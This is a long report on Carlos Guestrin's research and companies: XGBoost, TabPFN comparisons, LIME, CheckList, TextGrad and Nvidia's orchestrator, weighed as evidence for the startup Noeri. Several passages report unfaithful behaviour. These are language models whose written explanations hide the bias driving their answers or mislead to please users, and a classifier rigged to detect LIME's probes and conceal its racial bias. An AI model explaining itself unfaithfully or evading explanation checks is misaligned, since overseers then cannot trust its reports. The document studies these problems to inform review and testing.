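These speed-ups partly reflect how poorly Hadoop suited such problems. Low and colleagues could not test Pregel, which Google had not released, and they give no timings for Spark, a newer system that had extended MapReduce to repeated computation. The comparison with hand-written code is more informative. The film-rating and noun-phrase problems both had the structure GraphLab was built for. GraphLab kept up with the hand-written code on film ratings, where each piece of data needs a lot of calculation,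 but fell behind on noun phrases, where the machines spent most of their time exchanging data. Using 16 times as many machines made the video task ten times faster and the noun task only three times faster.

### From GraphLab to Dato, Turi and Apple

Guestrin moved to the University of Washington in 2012, and GraphLab became a company in Seattle the following year. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reports that the company raised $6.75 million from Madrona Venture Group and NEA, and a further $18.5 million in January 2015. It changed its name to Dato that month. A data-backup company called Datto complained within weeks, and after a long trademark dispute Dato renamed itself Turi in the summer of 2016.

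By then the company sold much more than a system for graphs. Its software helped developers build programs that recommend products, detect fraud or predict which customers are about to leave. Adobe was a customer, according to Siebel Scholars' *Apple Acquires Siebel Scholar Carlos Guestrin's Machine Learning Software Startup* (2016).

Apple bought Turi soon after its last name change. GeekWire reported a price of about $200 million, citing unnamed sources close to the deal. Neither side disclosed the price. Guestrin declined to comment, and Apple gave only its usual statement that it buys smaller companies from time to time. *Apple Buys a Machine-Learning Startup For a Reported $200 Million* (Meyer, 2016) relies on GeekWire, so it doesn't independently confirm the price. If the figure is right, Apple paid about eight times the $25.25 million that Turi had raised in those two rounds.

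Madrona and NEA have also invested in Noeri. They saw Guestrin run a company and probably made money from its sale, so their decision to invest again is good evidence of their confidence in him, but weaker evidence about Noeri's technology. It is unclear how well Turi would have done on its own, because it was only about three years old when Apple bought it and its revenue and profits are not public.

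### What Guestrin and Turi did at Apple

Guestrin became Apple's Senior Director of Machine Learning and AI, according to Stanford University's *Carlos Ernesto Guestrin*. In its biography of him, Noeri says he led machine learning and AI at Apple, which fits the title but could suggest that he ran all of Apple's work in the field. John Giannandrea, whom Apple had hired from Google, was in overall charge of that work from 2018.

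Turi Create, which Apple published as open-source software in December 2017, is the release that most clearly descends from Turi. BigDataWire's *Apple Releases Turi ML Software as Open Source* traces it to the software Apple acquired with the company. Turi Create let app developers add features such as image recognition or recommendations with a few lines of code. To build a recommender, a developer supplied the data, and the program chose a suitable kind of model. For images, the program started from a pretrained neural network, so the developer needed fewer examples.

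Developers could export the finished model to Core ML, Apple's library for running models on its devices. Apple was still promoting the tool in 2018, when its developers' conference included a session called *A Guide to Turi Create*. It later archived the project and no longer maintains the code. According to Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, the last change was in November 2023.

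Other links to Apple's products are less direct. BigDataWire also sees Turi's influence in Core ML itself, released in June 2017, but does not identify any Turi code in it. The description of The Data Wranglers' podcast episode *Machine Learning with Carlos Guestrin* credits Guestrin and his team with several features, including Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by recognising its owner. That claim concerns his team's work at Apple and doesn't show that Face ID used anything Turi had built.

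### How XGBoost learns from a table

XGBoost is for data in rows and columns, which is how companies keep most of their records. An insurer might have a row for each claim, with columns for the vehicle's type and age and the cost of the repair. It could use XGBoost to predict the cost of new claims.

A decision tree makes such a prediction through a series of questions about the columns, for instance whether the vehicle is a lorry. The answers lead to an endpoint, called a leaf, that holds a number. XGBoost adds up the numbers from many small trees. It builds them one at a time, fitting each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

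This technique, gradient boosting, was well known before XGBoost. Jerome Friedman, a statistician at Stanford, published it in 2001. In *XGBoost*, Chen and Guestrin (2016) describe their changes to the mathematics as minor improvements. Most of what was new in their program made it faster or let it handle more data.

XGBoost looks for trees that make the following total small:

$$\sum_i l(y_i,\hat y_i)+\sum_k\Big(\gamma\,T_k+\tfrac12\lambda\sum_{j} w_{kj}^2\Big).$$

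The first sum adds up the errors, where $l$ measures how far the prediction $\hat y_i$ for row $i$ is from the true value $y_i$. The second is a penalty called regularisation. Tree $k$ has $T_k$ leaves with values $w_{kj}$. Each leaf adds $\gamma$ to the penalty, and a higher $\lambda$ increases the penalty for large values. Without a penalty, the trees could fit chance patterns in the training data that won't recur in new claims.

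To build the next tree, XGBoost works out two numbers for each row. The gradient $g_i$ is how steeply the error rises as the current prediction rises, and $h_i$ is the second derivative, or how quickly that slope changes. Let $G$ and $H$ be the sums of these numbers over the rows in one leaf. Giving the leaf a value $w$ changes the total by approximately

$$G\,w+\tfrac12(H+\lambda)\,w^2,$$

which is lowest at $w^*=-G/(H+\lambda)$. Putting that value back in shows that the leaf can reduce the total by half of $S(G,H)=G^2/(H+\lambda)$. The benefit of splitting a leaf into a left part $L$ and a right part $R$ is then

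$$\text{gain}=\tfrac12\big[S(G_L,H_L)+S(G_R,H_R)-S(G_L+G_R,\;H_L+H_R)\big]-\gamma.$$

Suppose the current prediction is a repair cost of 5 for each of four claims, in thousands of dollars. Two lorries actually cost 7 each, and two cars cost 3 each. If $l$ is half the squared error, $g_i$ is the prediction minus the true cost and $h_i$ is 1. The gradients add up to −4 for the lorries and 4 for the cars, and the second derivatives add up to 2 for each pair. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0$, asking whether the vehicle is a lorry gives

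$$\text{gain}=\frac12\left[\frac{(-4)^2}{2+1}+\frac{4^2}{2+1}-\frac{0^2}{4+1}\right]=\frac{16}{3}\approx 5.33.$$

The leaf values are 4/3 for lorries and −4/3 for cars, so the predictions move to about 6.33 and 3.67. Before the split, the gradients cancelled out, and no single correction could have helped all four claims. A good split separates rows whose predictions are too low from rows whose predictions are too high.

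With $\lambda=0$, the leaf values would have been 2 and −2, which would remove the whole error. That is appealing in this example but risky with real claims, where two expensive lorries might be a coincidence. A second tree that makes the same split would correct part of the error left by the first tree, for a gain of about 0.59. If $\gamma$ were 1, the first split would still be worth making, with a gain of 4.33, but the second would not.

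XGBoost compares the possible questions about every column and picks the one with the highest gain. This is a greedy choice, as in sensor placement, but the 63% guarantee does not apply to trees. On very large tables, the program can save time by testing only some of the cut-off points in each column. When rows lack the value needed for a question, XGBoost calculates the gain with all of them sent left and then with all of them sent right, and keeps the better direction. If older claims tend to lack the vehicle's age, for example, XGBoost can learn to use the fact that the age is missing in its predictions.

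### XGBoost's users and its newer rivals

Chen and Guestrin reported that XGBoost ran more than ten times faster on one machine than the popular programs of the time. It spread quickly among people who enter prediction contests. Kaggle, a website that hosts these contests, published 29 winning solutions on its blog in 2015, and 17 of them used XGBoost. Eight of those 17 used only XGBoost to train their model. Deep neural networks, the next most popular method, appeared in 11 of the 29 solutions.

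*When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) still describes XGBoost and similar programs as strong, widely adopted baselines in health care and finance. But XGBoost is no longer the most accurate on standard tests, and its strongest rivals work very differently.

TabPFN, from Prior Labs, is a neural network that its developers train in advance on millions of artificial tables. When an insurer gives it a table of past claims and their costs, TabPFN uses these rows as context and predicts the costs of new claims without adjusting its weights. XGBoost has to build a new set of trees for each table, and users usually try many settings to get the best results.

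The leading comparison is TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that its organisers chose from 1,053 (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). It rates methods on the Elo scale from chess. A method rated $d$ points above another should win a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of their comparisons. The following ratings come from *TabArena* (2025) and Prior Labs' September 2026 report, *TabPFN-3.5*. "Tuned" methods had their settings adjusted and several versions combined.

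| Method | Rating, 2025 | Rating, 2026 | Training time per 1,000 rows, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, default settings | 1229 | 1203 | 1.9 seconds |
| XGBoost, tuned | 1446 | 1352 | 693 seconds |
| LightGBM (another tree program), tuned | 1532 | 1404 | 417 seconds |
| RealMLP (a conventional neural network), tuned | 1569 | 1474 | 2,951 seconds |
| TabPFN, version 2 (tuned) and version 3.5 | 1414 | 1866 | 1.8 seconds |

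In 2025 tuned XGBoost was slightly ahead of TabPFN, with an expected win rate of about 55% in comparisons. By September 2026 it trailed by 514 rating points, which put its expected win rate at about 5%. Its recorded running times are identical in both years, so the drop most likely reflects stronger competitors rather than any decline in XGBoost itself. With default settings it still makes predictions about four times faster than TabPFN-3.5, and it doesn't need a graphics chip.

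The older methods fare better in broader tests. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 3,030 datasets without tuning and found no overall winner among trees, conventional neural networks and TabPFN. However, they used an early version of TabPFN that could handle only 1,815 of the datasets.

Most tests also pick the rows to be predicted at random, so they resemble the training rows. An insurer more often wants predictions for next year, or for a region it has just entered. *Beyond IID* (2026) included both situations in BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 datasets. The pretrained models did best on small tables with random test rows and were competitive at predicting later periods from up to 100,000 rows. Trees and conventional neural networks did better on larger tables and when the test rows came from a new group, such as another hospital or country. The benchmark's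 rules partly explain the result for large tables, because two of the three pretrained models did not run on those tables and received the score of a simple tree method instead.

TabPFN-3.5 came out three months later and ranked first overall on BeyondArena. Tuned neural networks still did better on new groups, later periods and large tables, though TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of them on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs has a commercial interest in these results, and some of its staff also worked on *Beyond IID*, but that benchmark did expose weaknesses in the company's own product.

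Guestrin now works on pretrained models for tables himself. He co-wrote *PluRel* (2026), which uses artificial databases to train models that read several linked tables at once, such as an insurer's customers, policies and claims. In Prior Labs' tests, a version of TabPFN for linked tables beat a system based on PluRel in 57% of comparisons.

### TVM

Chen also led the work on TVM, a compiler for neural networks that Guestrin co-authored. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. The steps in multiplying two large tables of numbers can run in many orders, and an order that is fast on a phone may be slow on a server. Engineers used to find good versions by hand for each kind of chip. TVM tries many versions automatically, using a model trained on earlier timings to predict which are worth testing. By default, that model was XGBoost. *TVM* (2018) describes the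 manual work it replaces as labour-intensive and highly specialised. Noeri has much the same motive for its *Create* aim, which is to automate the craft of building AI. The company does not mention TVM in explaining that aim, so the connection is inferred from the similar purpose and Guestrin's part in both.

### The count of seven startups

Noeri calls itself Guestrin's seventh startup but names only Turi among the earlier six. GraphLab, Dato and Turi were one company under three names, so they should count once. Two other companies, Visual Layer and Virtue AI, publicly list him as a co-founder. Visual Layer makes tools for finding errors in large image collections. He started it with Amir Alush and with Danny Bickson, who had worked on GraphLab. Virtue AI, which sells security and safety testing for AI systems, named him as a founder when it launched in 2025.

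Noeri brings the total to four. Guestrin's Stanford biography also lists him as a technical advisor to OctoML, a company that grew out of TVM, so Noeri may be counting companies he advised as well as those he founded. Even with OctoML included, at least two of the seven remain unidentified. Guestrin has a lot of experience with new companies, but calculating his success rate would require knowing what happened to each one.

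### From general tools to a service for each customer

XGBoost, Turi Create and TVM are each a single program that makes something different for every user. XGBoost builds a set of trees for one table, Turi Create builds a recommender for one app, and TVM generates fast code for one chip. Noeri wants to do the same for agents, which makes Guestrin's record more relevant than if he had only built finished products that work the same way for everybody.

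But the people who downloaded XGBoost did much of the work themselves. They decided what to predict, prepared the columns and checked whether the results made sense. Chen and Guestrin acknowledge that this kind of work was important to the winning Kaggle solutions. If XGBoost failed on somebody's problem, that person could try another program, and nobody recorded the failure. Its popularity therefore shows that it was useful to many people, but not how often it would succeed for a customer picked at random, which is what matters to a company that charges for results.

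Noeri says that it "works alongside your teams", so its own staff may have to do some of this fitting. If each customer needed two months of an engineer's time, a hundred customers would need almost 17 years of work, whereas the hundredth download of XGBoost required practically no extra work from its developers. The business would look much more like a software company, and less like a consultancy, if the system learned to do most of the fitting itself. Noeri has published nothing that would let outsiders estimate the work per customer.

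An agent's results are also harder to check. An insurer can test XGBoost's predictions against known repair costs, but it probably has no comparable record of whether its agent's replies to claimants were clear and fair.

A set of XGBoost trees trained on one insurer's claims is a simple kind of specialised AI, and for years such models were very hard to beat on data in tables. Then they were overtaken on the standard benchmark by TabPFN, a model that Prior Labs trained in advance and that needs no further training on a user's own data. The technical bet on fine-tuned agents carries a similar risk, because a general language model might be able to read a company's past cases and do the job equally well.

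The parallel is limited because TabPFN-3.5 is itself specialized for tables and has 220 million weights, far fewer than a frontier language model. It also still needs the insurer's own rows to predict anything. Training a separate model on those rows became less valuable, though it still helps in some of the harder cases, such as very large tables.

Noeri could adapt to such a change, because its system can also improve an agent's instructions and tools without training a model, but its customers would then own less of the result. Prior Labs publishes the weights of TabPFN-3.5 under its own licence and offers the most accurate version through its online service. An insurer that replaced its XGBoost trees with that service would gain accuracy but would no longer have its own model.

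## Explaining and testing a model before trusting it

A tuned XGBoost model can contain hundreds of trees, too many for anyone to read, and a good score on past claims doesn't show how the model reached its predictions. Guestrin worked on this problem at Washington with Marco Tulio Ribeiro, then his doctoral student, and Sameer Singh. They developed LIME, which explains single predictions, and later helped create CheckList, which tests language systems. Noeri's home page mentions neither method, so any link to the product is inferred from Guestrin's part in both and from Noeri's rule that every change comes with an explanation and needs a person's approval.

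Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it sounds reasonable, whether or not it is true. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) credits the distinction to Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. Suppose an insurer's model sends a letter to an assessor, and the stated reason is that the letter mentions an injury. Staff would accept that, because injuries often need an assessor. But if the model had responded to a particular garage's letterhead instead, it would also send that garage's routine claims to an assessor.

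### How LIME explains a prediction

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works with any model because it needs only the model's answers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Break the input into pieces that people recognise, such as the words of a letter or patches of a photograph.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with some pieces removed at random.
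3. Run the model on every copy and record its answers.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the recorded answers, using only a handful of pieces. The pieces with the largest multipliers are the explanation.

Let $z_j$ be 1 if piece $j$ is still in a copy $z$ and 0 if it is gone. The simple model is $g(z)=b+\sum_j w_j z_j$, and LIME looks for the multipliers $w_j$ that minimise

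$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2,$$

where $f(z)$ is the original model's answer and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for closeness to the original input $x$.

In the insurer's case, the model might give the full letter a 90% chance of needing an assessor. Without the word "injury" the chance is 85%, without the letterhead it is 30%, and without either it is 25%. The simple model that fits these predictions is $g = 0.25 + 0.05\,z_{\text{injury}} + 0.60\,z_{\text{letterhead}}$, so the letterhead affects the prediction twelve times as much as the word "injury".

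This holds only for letters close to the original. Even there, a weighted sum can fit poorly, for instance if the model reacts to two words only when they appear together. To test whether LIME's explanations matched what a model actually used, Ribeiro and his co-authors trained models that could use at most ten words of any product review, so they knew the right explanation in advance. LIME recovered more than 90% of the important words.

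In their best-known experiment, they deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Two were wrong, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which showed the patches that had led to each prediction.

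| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study was small and had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without seeing explanations. The fault was also easy to recognise, because snow isn't part of a wolf. A claims manager may find it much harder to tell whether a highlighted phrase is a good reason for a decision.

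### Unstable and rigged explanations

LIME randomly alters copies of an input, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran it 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 copies each time. Each run listed the five most important measurements, but only three appeared consistently.

Their repair tests whether one feature's lead over the next could be due to chance, and generates more copies if so. They measured agreement between two lists as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either. For a neural network that predicts sepsis from hospital records, LIME's top-five lists for two patients had average agreements of 0.26 and 0.18, or about one or two shared features out of five. The repair raised agreement to 1.0 and 0.78.

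The repaired method could use up to 100,000 copies per explanation, and the model has to process every one. That much computation would matter for a large language model. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that processing fewer copies to save time makes the inconsistency worse. Stable explanations could also still be wrong, if the method makes the same mistake each time.

A model's builders can also deliberately hide how it works. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019), a team that included Singh, one of LIME's inventors, built a classifier that labelled defendants as likely to reoffend based only on race. To hide this from LIME, they trained a second classifier to recognise the altered copies of records that LIME makes, which look unlike real ones. The system then used race for real records and a made-up, irrelevant feature for LIME's copies.

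On real defendants, the disguised system gave the same answers as the racist classifier every time, but LIME named the irrelevant feature as the most important in 100% of the test cases. SHAP, another popular method that alters inputs, did so in 84% of cases. The trick failed when the second classifier couldn't distinguish copies from real records, so one defence might be to make the copies more realistic. Sean Saito and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2020, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another defence.

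An insurer has little reason to rig a model against its own staff, but a supplier that wants a sale might rig one, and so might an insurer that has to satisfy a regulator.

### Testing one ability at a time with CheckList

CheckList borrows from software testing. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), the team, again with Guestrin and Singh, divided language use into abilities such as handling negation, names and the order of events. They proposed three kinds of test for each:

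- A *minimum functionality test* uses many simple cases with known answers.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one person's name with another.
- A *directional test* makes a change that should move the answer a particular way, or at least not the opposite way.

Testers can write a template, such as "I didn't love the food", and have software fill in other verbs and nouns to produce hundreds of test cases. The team tried this on three commercial services for sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the share of cases that each service failed.

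| What the test checks | Example | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" plus a negative word isn't negative | "The food is not poor." | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| The same, with the negation at the end | "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | 100% | 90.4% | 100% |
| A current opinion outweighs an old one | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | 41.0% | 36.6% | 42.2% |
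| A different place name changes nothing | "Cuba" becomes "Canada" | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| An added insult doesn't raise the score | "You are lame." | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

Ordinary accuracy scores had not revealed such faults. A version of BERT was right on 91.5% of the benchmark sentences containing negation, but failed 84.8% of the cases with negation at the end. Microsoft's team, which already tested its service extensively, found many previously unknown faults in a session of about five hours. In a separate study, 18 language-technology practitioners each had two hours to test a model. Those without CheckList found an average of 2.2 significant faults, and those with its list of abilities and templates found 6.2.

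These services date from 2019, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current models. The method is still useful, and *Humanity's First Exam* found faults in 2026 models with a similar approach, testing them on close variants of easy questions. Passing such tests shows only that a system can handle the cases the testers thought to include.

Invariance tests could be especially useful to Noeri's customers because they don't require anyone to know the right answer. An insurer could change the claimant's name in 1,000 old letters and count how often the agent's decision changes. This would reveal a fault even if nobody had ever corrected those decisions.

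### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can explain a decision in ordinary sentences, and Noeri's system probably does this, though the company has not published its method. LIME at least bases its explanation on many runs of the model, whereas a written explanation is just more text from a program trained to produce likely text, and may not match the computation behind the decision. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern.

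*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reported more encouraging results. It tested whether a model's stated reasons helped other models predict its behaviour. They did for every model in the study, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, so the reasons are informative but far from a full account.

It is unclear whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models had to edit an input so that their own answer would change. Each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no such steady trend beyond fairly weak models. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions whether existing tests suit these explanations. It warns that a model may give a misleading reason to please the user and, like LIME,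 can give different explanations in different runs on the same input.

Faithfulness matters most to Noeri's customers when the system retrains a model, because a manager can't read the changed weights. When the system adds a line of instructions instead, the manager can look up the letters the agent misread and check later whether it makes fewer such mistakes, without knowing what happened inside the agent.

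Dina compares the approval step to a code review, in which one programmer checks another's changes. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that AI agents' descriptions of their changes generally matched the code in meaning. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) reports that the two can differ, and that reviewers rely on the description to learn a change's purpose and scope. Even an accurate description doesn't show that the change is a good idea.

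### Whether reviewers catch bad suggestions

Explanations can worsen over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations raised trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources helped people reject the incorrect ones. It also cites evidence that explanations prevent blind acceptance only if they make checking a suggestion easier or more worthwhile than trusting it.

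In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers made teaching decisions with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more mistakes than people who didn't, whether the suggestion came as a label, written reasoning or highlighted text. Tutors, who had more expertise, generally resisted wrong suggestions better than the online workers, but with written reasoning alone, the two groups did not differ significantly. This is worrying for Noeri, whose explanations may take much the same form.

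*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right, but there was no significant gain on the 76 it got wrong, which were the majority.

Review can still be worthwhile. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people checking court cases against legal requirements. People with an AI assistant accepted some of its mistakes but caught most of them, and its good advice helped them more than the mistakes they accepted hurt them. But the assistant was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement, so following it was fairly safe. Managers would face more risk with a system that often proposed harmful changes.

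The order and form of the information may matter more than urging people to be careful. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think harder about an AI's plan, and none improved accuracy significantly over no prompt. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that showing people who were checking facts only the evidence the AI had gathered, without its verdict, helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Noeri could similarly show a manager the misread letters before its recommendation.

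### Measuring results on the customer's own traffic

The measurements Noeri promises on the customer's own traffic may be a stronger check than the explanation, because they test whether a change reduces mistakes, which a convincing explanation doesn't guarantee. They also work for retrained models. The insurer could randomly assign letters to the old and new versions of its agent and compare their error rates.

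Small improvements take many letters to confirm. If the error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of letters that each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

To confirm a fall from 10% to 8%, the insurer would need about 3,200 letters for each version, and someone would have to work out the right answer for each one. Testing many changes also raises the risk of a false positive. If 20 useless changes each have a 5% chance of looking like an improvement, there is a 64% chance that at least one will.

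The LIME experiments showed that measurement can also make the wrong model look better. Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a classifier to tell whether posts came from an online group about Christianity or one about atheism, and compared it with a version trained without many of the misleading words.

| | New posts from the same collection | Web pages on the same subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
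| Cleaned version | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier relied on clues such as "Posting", a word from the message headers that appeared almost entirely in the atheism group. It was more accurate on the posts, but most of the online workers who saw explanations from both classifiers picked the cleaned version, though they weren't machine learning experts. An insurer that tests its agent on its own letters avoids this mismatch between test data and real use at first, because the agent has to handle those same letters. The problem could still arise if the insurer redesigns its claim form or expands to another region.

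If the insurer measures mistakes by counting staff corrections, a worse agent can appear better. Suppose the agent misreads 10% of letters and staff catch 80% of those mistakes, so the recorded error rate is 8%. A new version misreads 12%, but its explanations are so persuasive that staff catch only 40% of the mistakes, and the recorded rate falls to 4.8%. To avoid this, the insurer could have staff judge a random sample of letters without seeing the agent's answer or its reasons.

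## Improving the instructions, tools and choice of models around a task

Once an insurer has counted its agent's mistakes, it can try to reduce them without retraining anything by rewriting the agent's instructions, adding or removing tools, and sending some steps to a cheaper or more specialised model. Noeri's system proposes all these changes, and both founders had worked on automating them before the company existed. Most of that work can be linked to the product only by inference from its authors and similar purpose. The exception is a project with Stanford microbiologists, which Choi describes as a source of the idea for Noeri.

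### Passing criticism back through a system

A neural network learns through backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the network's output to calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed that error. This requires a formula for every step, and developers have none for a web search or a closed language model's reply. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the backward pass but replaces the calculated numbers with written criticism. Guestrin was one of the paper's seven authors.

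In one experiment they improved the instructions that GPT-3.5, then a cheap OpenAI model, followed when counting objects. A typical question might mention two violins, a cat and a drum, and ask for the number of musical instruments. The starting instructions told the model little more than to think step by step and put a number on the last line. Each round then worked like this:

1. GPT-3.5 answers three training questions under the current instructions.
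2. A program compares each final number with the right answer.
3. GPT-4o, a stronger model, reads the results and writes what is wrong with each answer.
4. GPT-4o reads that criticism alongside the instructions and explains how the instructions should change.
5. GPT-4o combines the advice from all three questions and writes new instructions.
6. The new instructions replace the old ones only if they score higher on a separate set of validation questions.

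After 12 rounds, GPT-3.5's instructions were to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities, check that each item was relevant to the question, and double-check the total. Accuracy on new questions rose from 77.8% to 91.9%. The method changed only the instructions, which anyone can read, and left the model's weights as they were.

The method extends to systems with many parts. Let $C(v)$ be the criticism of part $v$. TextGrad gathers it from every later part $w$ that used $v$:

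$$C(v)=\bigcup_{w\ \text{uses}\ v}\mathrm{LLM}\big(v,\;w,\;C(w)\big).$$

Each term is one request to a language model. The model receives $v$, the result produced from $v$ and the criticism of that result, and outputs an explanation of how to improve $v$. A system with ten connections between its parts therefore needs up to ten extra requests per round to collect the criticism.

The table compares the results on three tasks with those of DSPy, an established program that adds as many as eight worked examples to the instructions.

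| Task | Starting instructions | DSPy | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 77.8% | 84.9% | 91.9% |
| Sorting words | 76.7% | 79.8% | 79.8% |
| School maths problems | 72.9% | 81.1% | 81.1% |

TextGrad matched or beat DSPy without adding examples, which make every request longer and more expensive. The gain on word sorting was about three questions in a test of 100 and could be chance. On the maths problems, using both methods together gave 82.1%. As in distillation, a strong model helped a weaker one, but it did so by writing a paragraph of advice. The insurer would pay for the strong model to write the instructions and then run the cheaper one.

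Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the comparison with gradients a metaphor. In ordinary training, a small enough step in the calculated direction reduces the error on the examples used to calculate it. Following written criticism may not reduce the error, because GPT-4o can misidentify its cause. The validation check in step 6 has to catch bad advice, which requires questions with known answers. The counting task used 50 questions for training and another 100 for validation, so an insurer copying this design would have to work out the right decision for 150 letters.

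The cause of an error is especially hard to find when several parts feed into one result. *How to Correctly do Semantic Backpropagation on Language-based Agentic Systems* (2024) treats TextGrad as a special case of a broader method. In the special case, each part is criticised without regard to the other parts that contributed to the same result. Suppose an agent rejects a valid claim after reading a summary of the letter and an outdated copy of the policy. A critic that looks only at the summary and the rejection might rewrite the summarising step, even though it was working well.

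TextGrad can also revise a single answer instead of the instructions behind many answers. On LeetCode Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, GPT-4o solved 23% at the first attempt, 31% with an earlier self-criticism method and 36% with TextGrad. On graduate-level science questions, its score rose from 51% to 55%. The researchers revised each science answer three times and took a majority vote over all the versions, but compared the result with single answers, so some of the gain may come from the vote.

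They tried the same approach on molecules and on radiotherapy plans. For each of 58 proteins, GPT-4o started from a small chemical fragment and revised it over ten rounds to improve two scores, how tightly the molecule should bind to the protein and how much it resembles a usable drug. For the 29 proteins that already had approved drugs, the molecules scored about the same as those drugs on binding and higher on drug-likeness. Both scores were computer estimates, so the experiment shows that written criticism can improve a numerical target, but not that it can find a medicine. Even so, the molecule experiment is the part of Guestrin's work on agents closest to Noeri's plans for scientists.

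### Training a small model to delegate

An orchestrator is a model that chooses which tools and other models to call at each step of a task. Nvidia describes its orchestrator as a supervisor that considers whether the user wants a fast, cheap or highly accurate result. *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025) explains how Nvidia's researchers trained it. The paper's authors include Choi and Ximing Lu, a member of Noeri's founding team.

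They first checked whether training was necessary. In a trial on 300 exam questions, they told two existing models to get the best results at the lowest cost and let them call four others. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, passed the work to GPT-5 73% of the time. GPT-5 chose itself or its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, 98% of the time. Neither model seemed to compare the options much.

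Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to become Orchestrator-8B. At each turn, it reasons about the problem, calls one tool and reads the reply, for up to 50 turns. The tools include web search, a program that runs code, models that specialise in maths or coding, and large general models such as GPT-5. To give the orchestrator information about a model's abilities, the researchers had that model attempt ten sample tasks and had another model describe how it did. Qwen3-32B, for instance, was described as good at biology but unreliable on exact chemical names.

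#### The reward for a good attempt

The training method was reinforcement learning. The orchestrator makes several attempts at a task, and each attempt $\tau$ gets a list of measurements $m_k(\tau)$. These are 1 or 0 for correctness, the cost in dollars with a minus sign, the time taken with a minus sign, and the number of calls to each tool. Each measurement is then rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest value in the group to 1 for the highest:

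$$\tilde m_k(\tau)=\frac{m_k(\tau)-\min m_k}{\max m_k-\min m_k}.$$

A user's preferences are weights $p_k$ between 0 and 1. The reward is $R(\tau)=\sum_k p_k\,\tilde m_k(\tau)$ for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one.

In an example with three attempts at one task, correctness has weight 1, cost has weight 0.5 and everything else has weight 0. The cheapest attempt cost $0.05 and the most expensive cost $0.40, so the attempt that cost $0.10 has a scaled cost score of $(0.40-0.10)/(0.40-0.05)\approx 0.86$.

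| Attempt | Correctness score | Cost score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, $0.10 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.86 ≈ 1.43 |
| Correct, $0.40 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, $0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward, 0.81, from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, 0.60. This gives about 1.03, 0.32 and −1.35, and training makes attempts like the first two more likely and attempts like the last one less likely. The wrong attempt gets no reward for being cheap. If it did, it would have earned 0.5, and an orchestrator might have learned to give up early on hard problems.

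Because the scaling is relative to the group, small differences can have a large effect. If every attempt is correct, the correctness scores are all the same, and the formula drops them. Two correct attempts that cost $0.10 and $0.11 would then earn 0.5 and 0, the largest gap the formula allows for cost. That is reasonable if the aim is to make easy tasks as cheap as possible, but a user who hardly cares about one cent might prefer a fixed scale.

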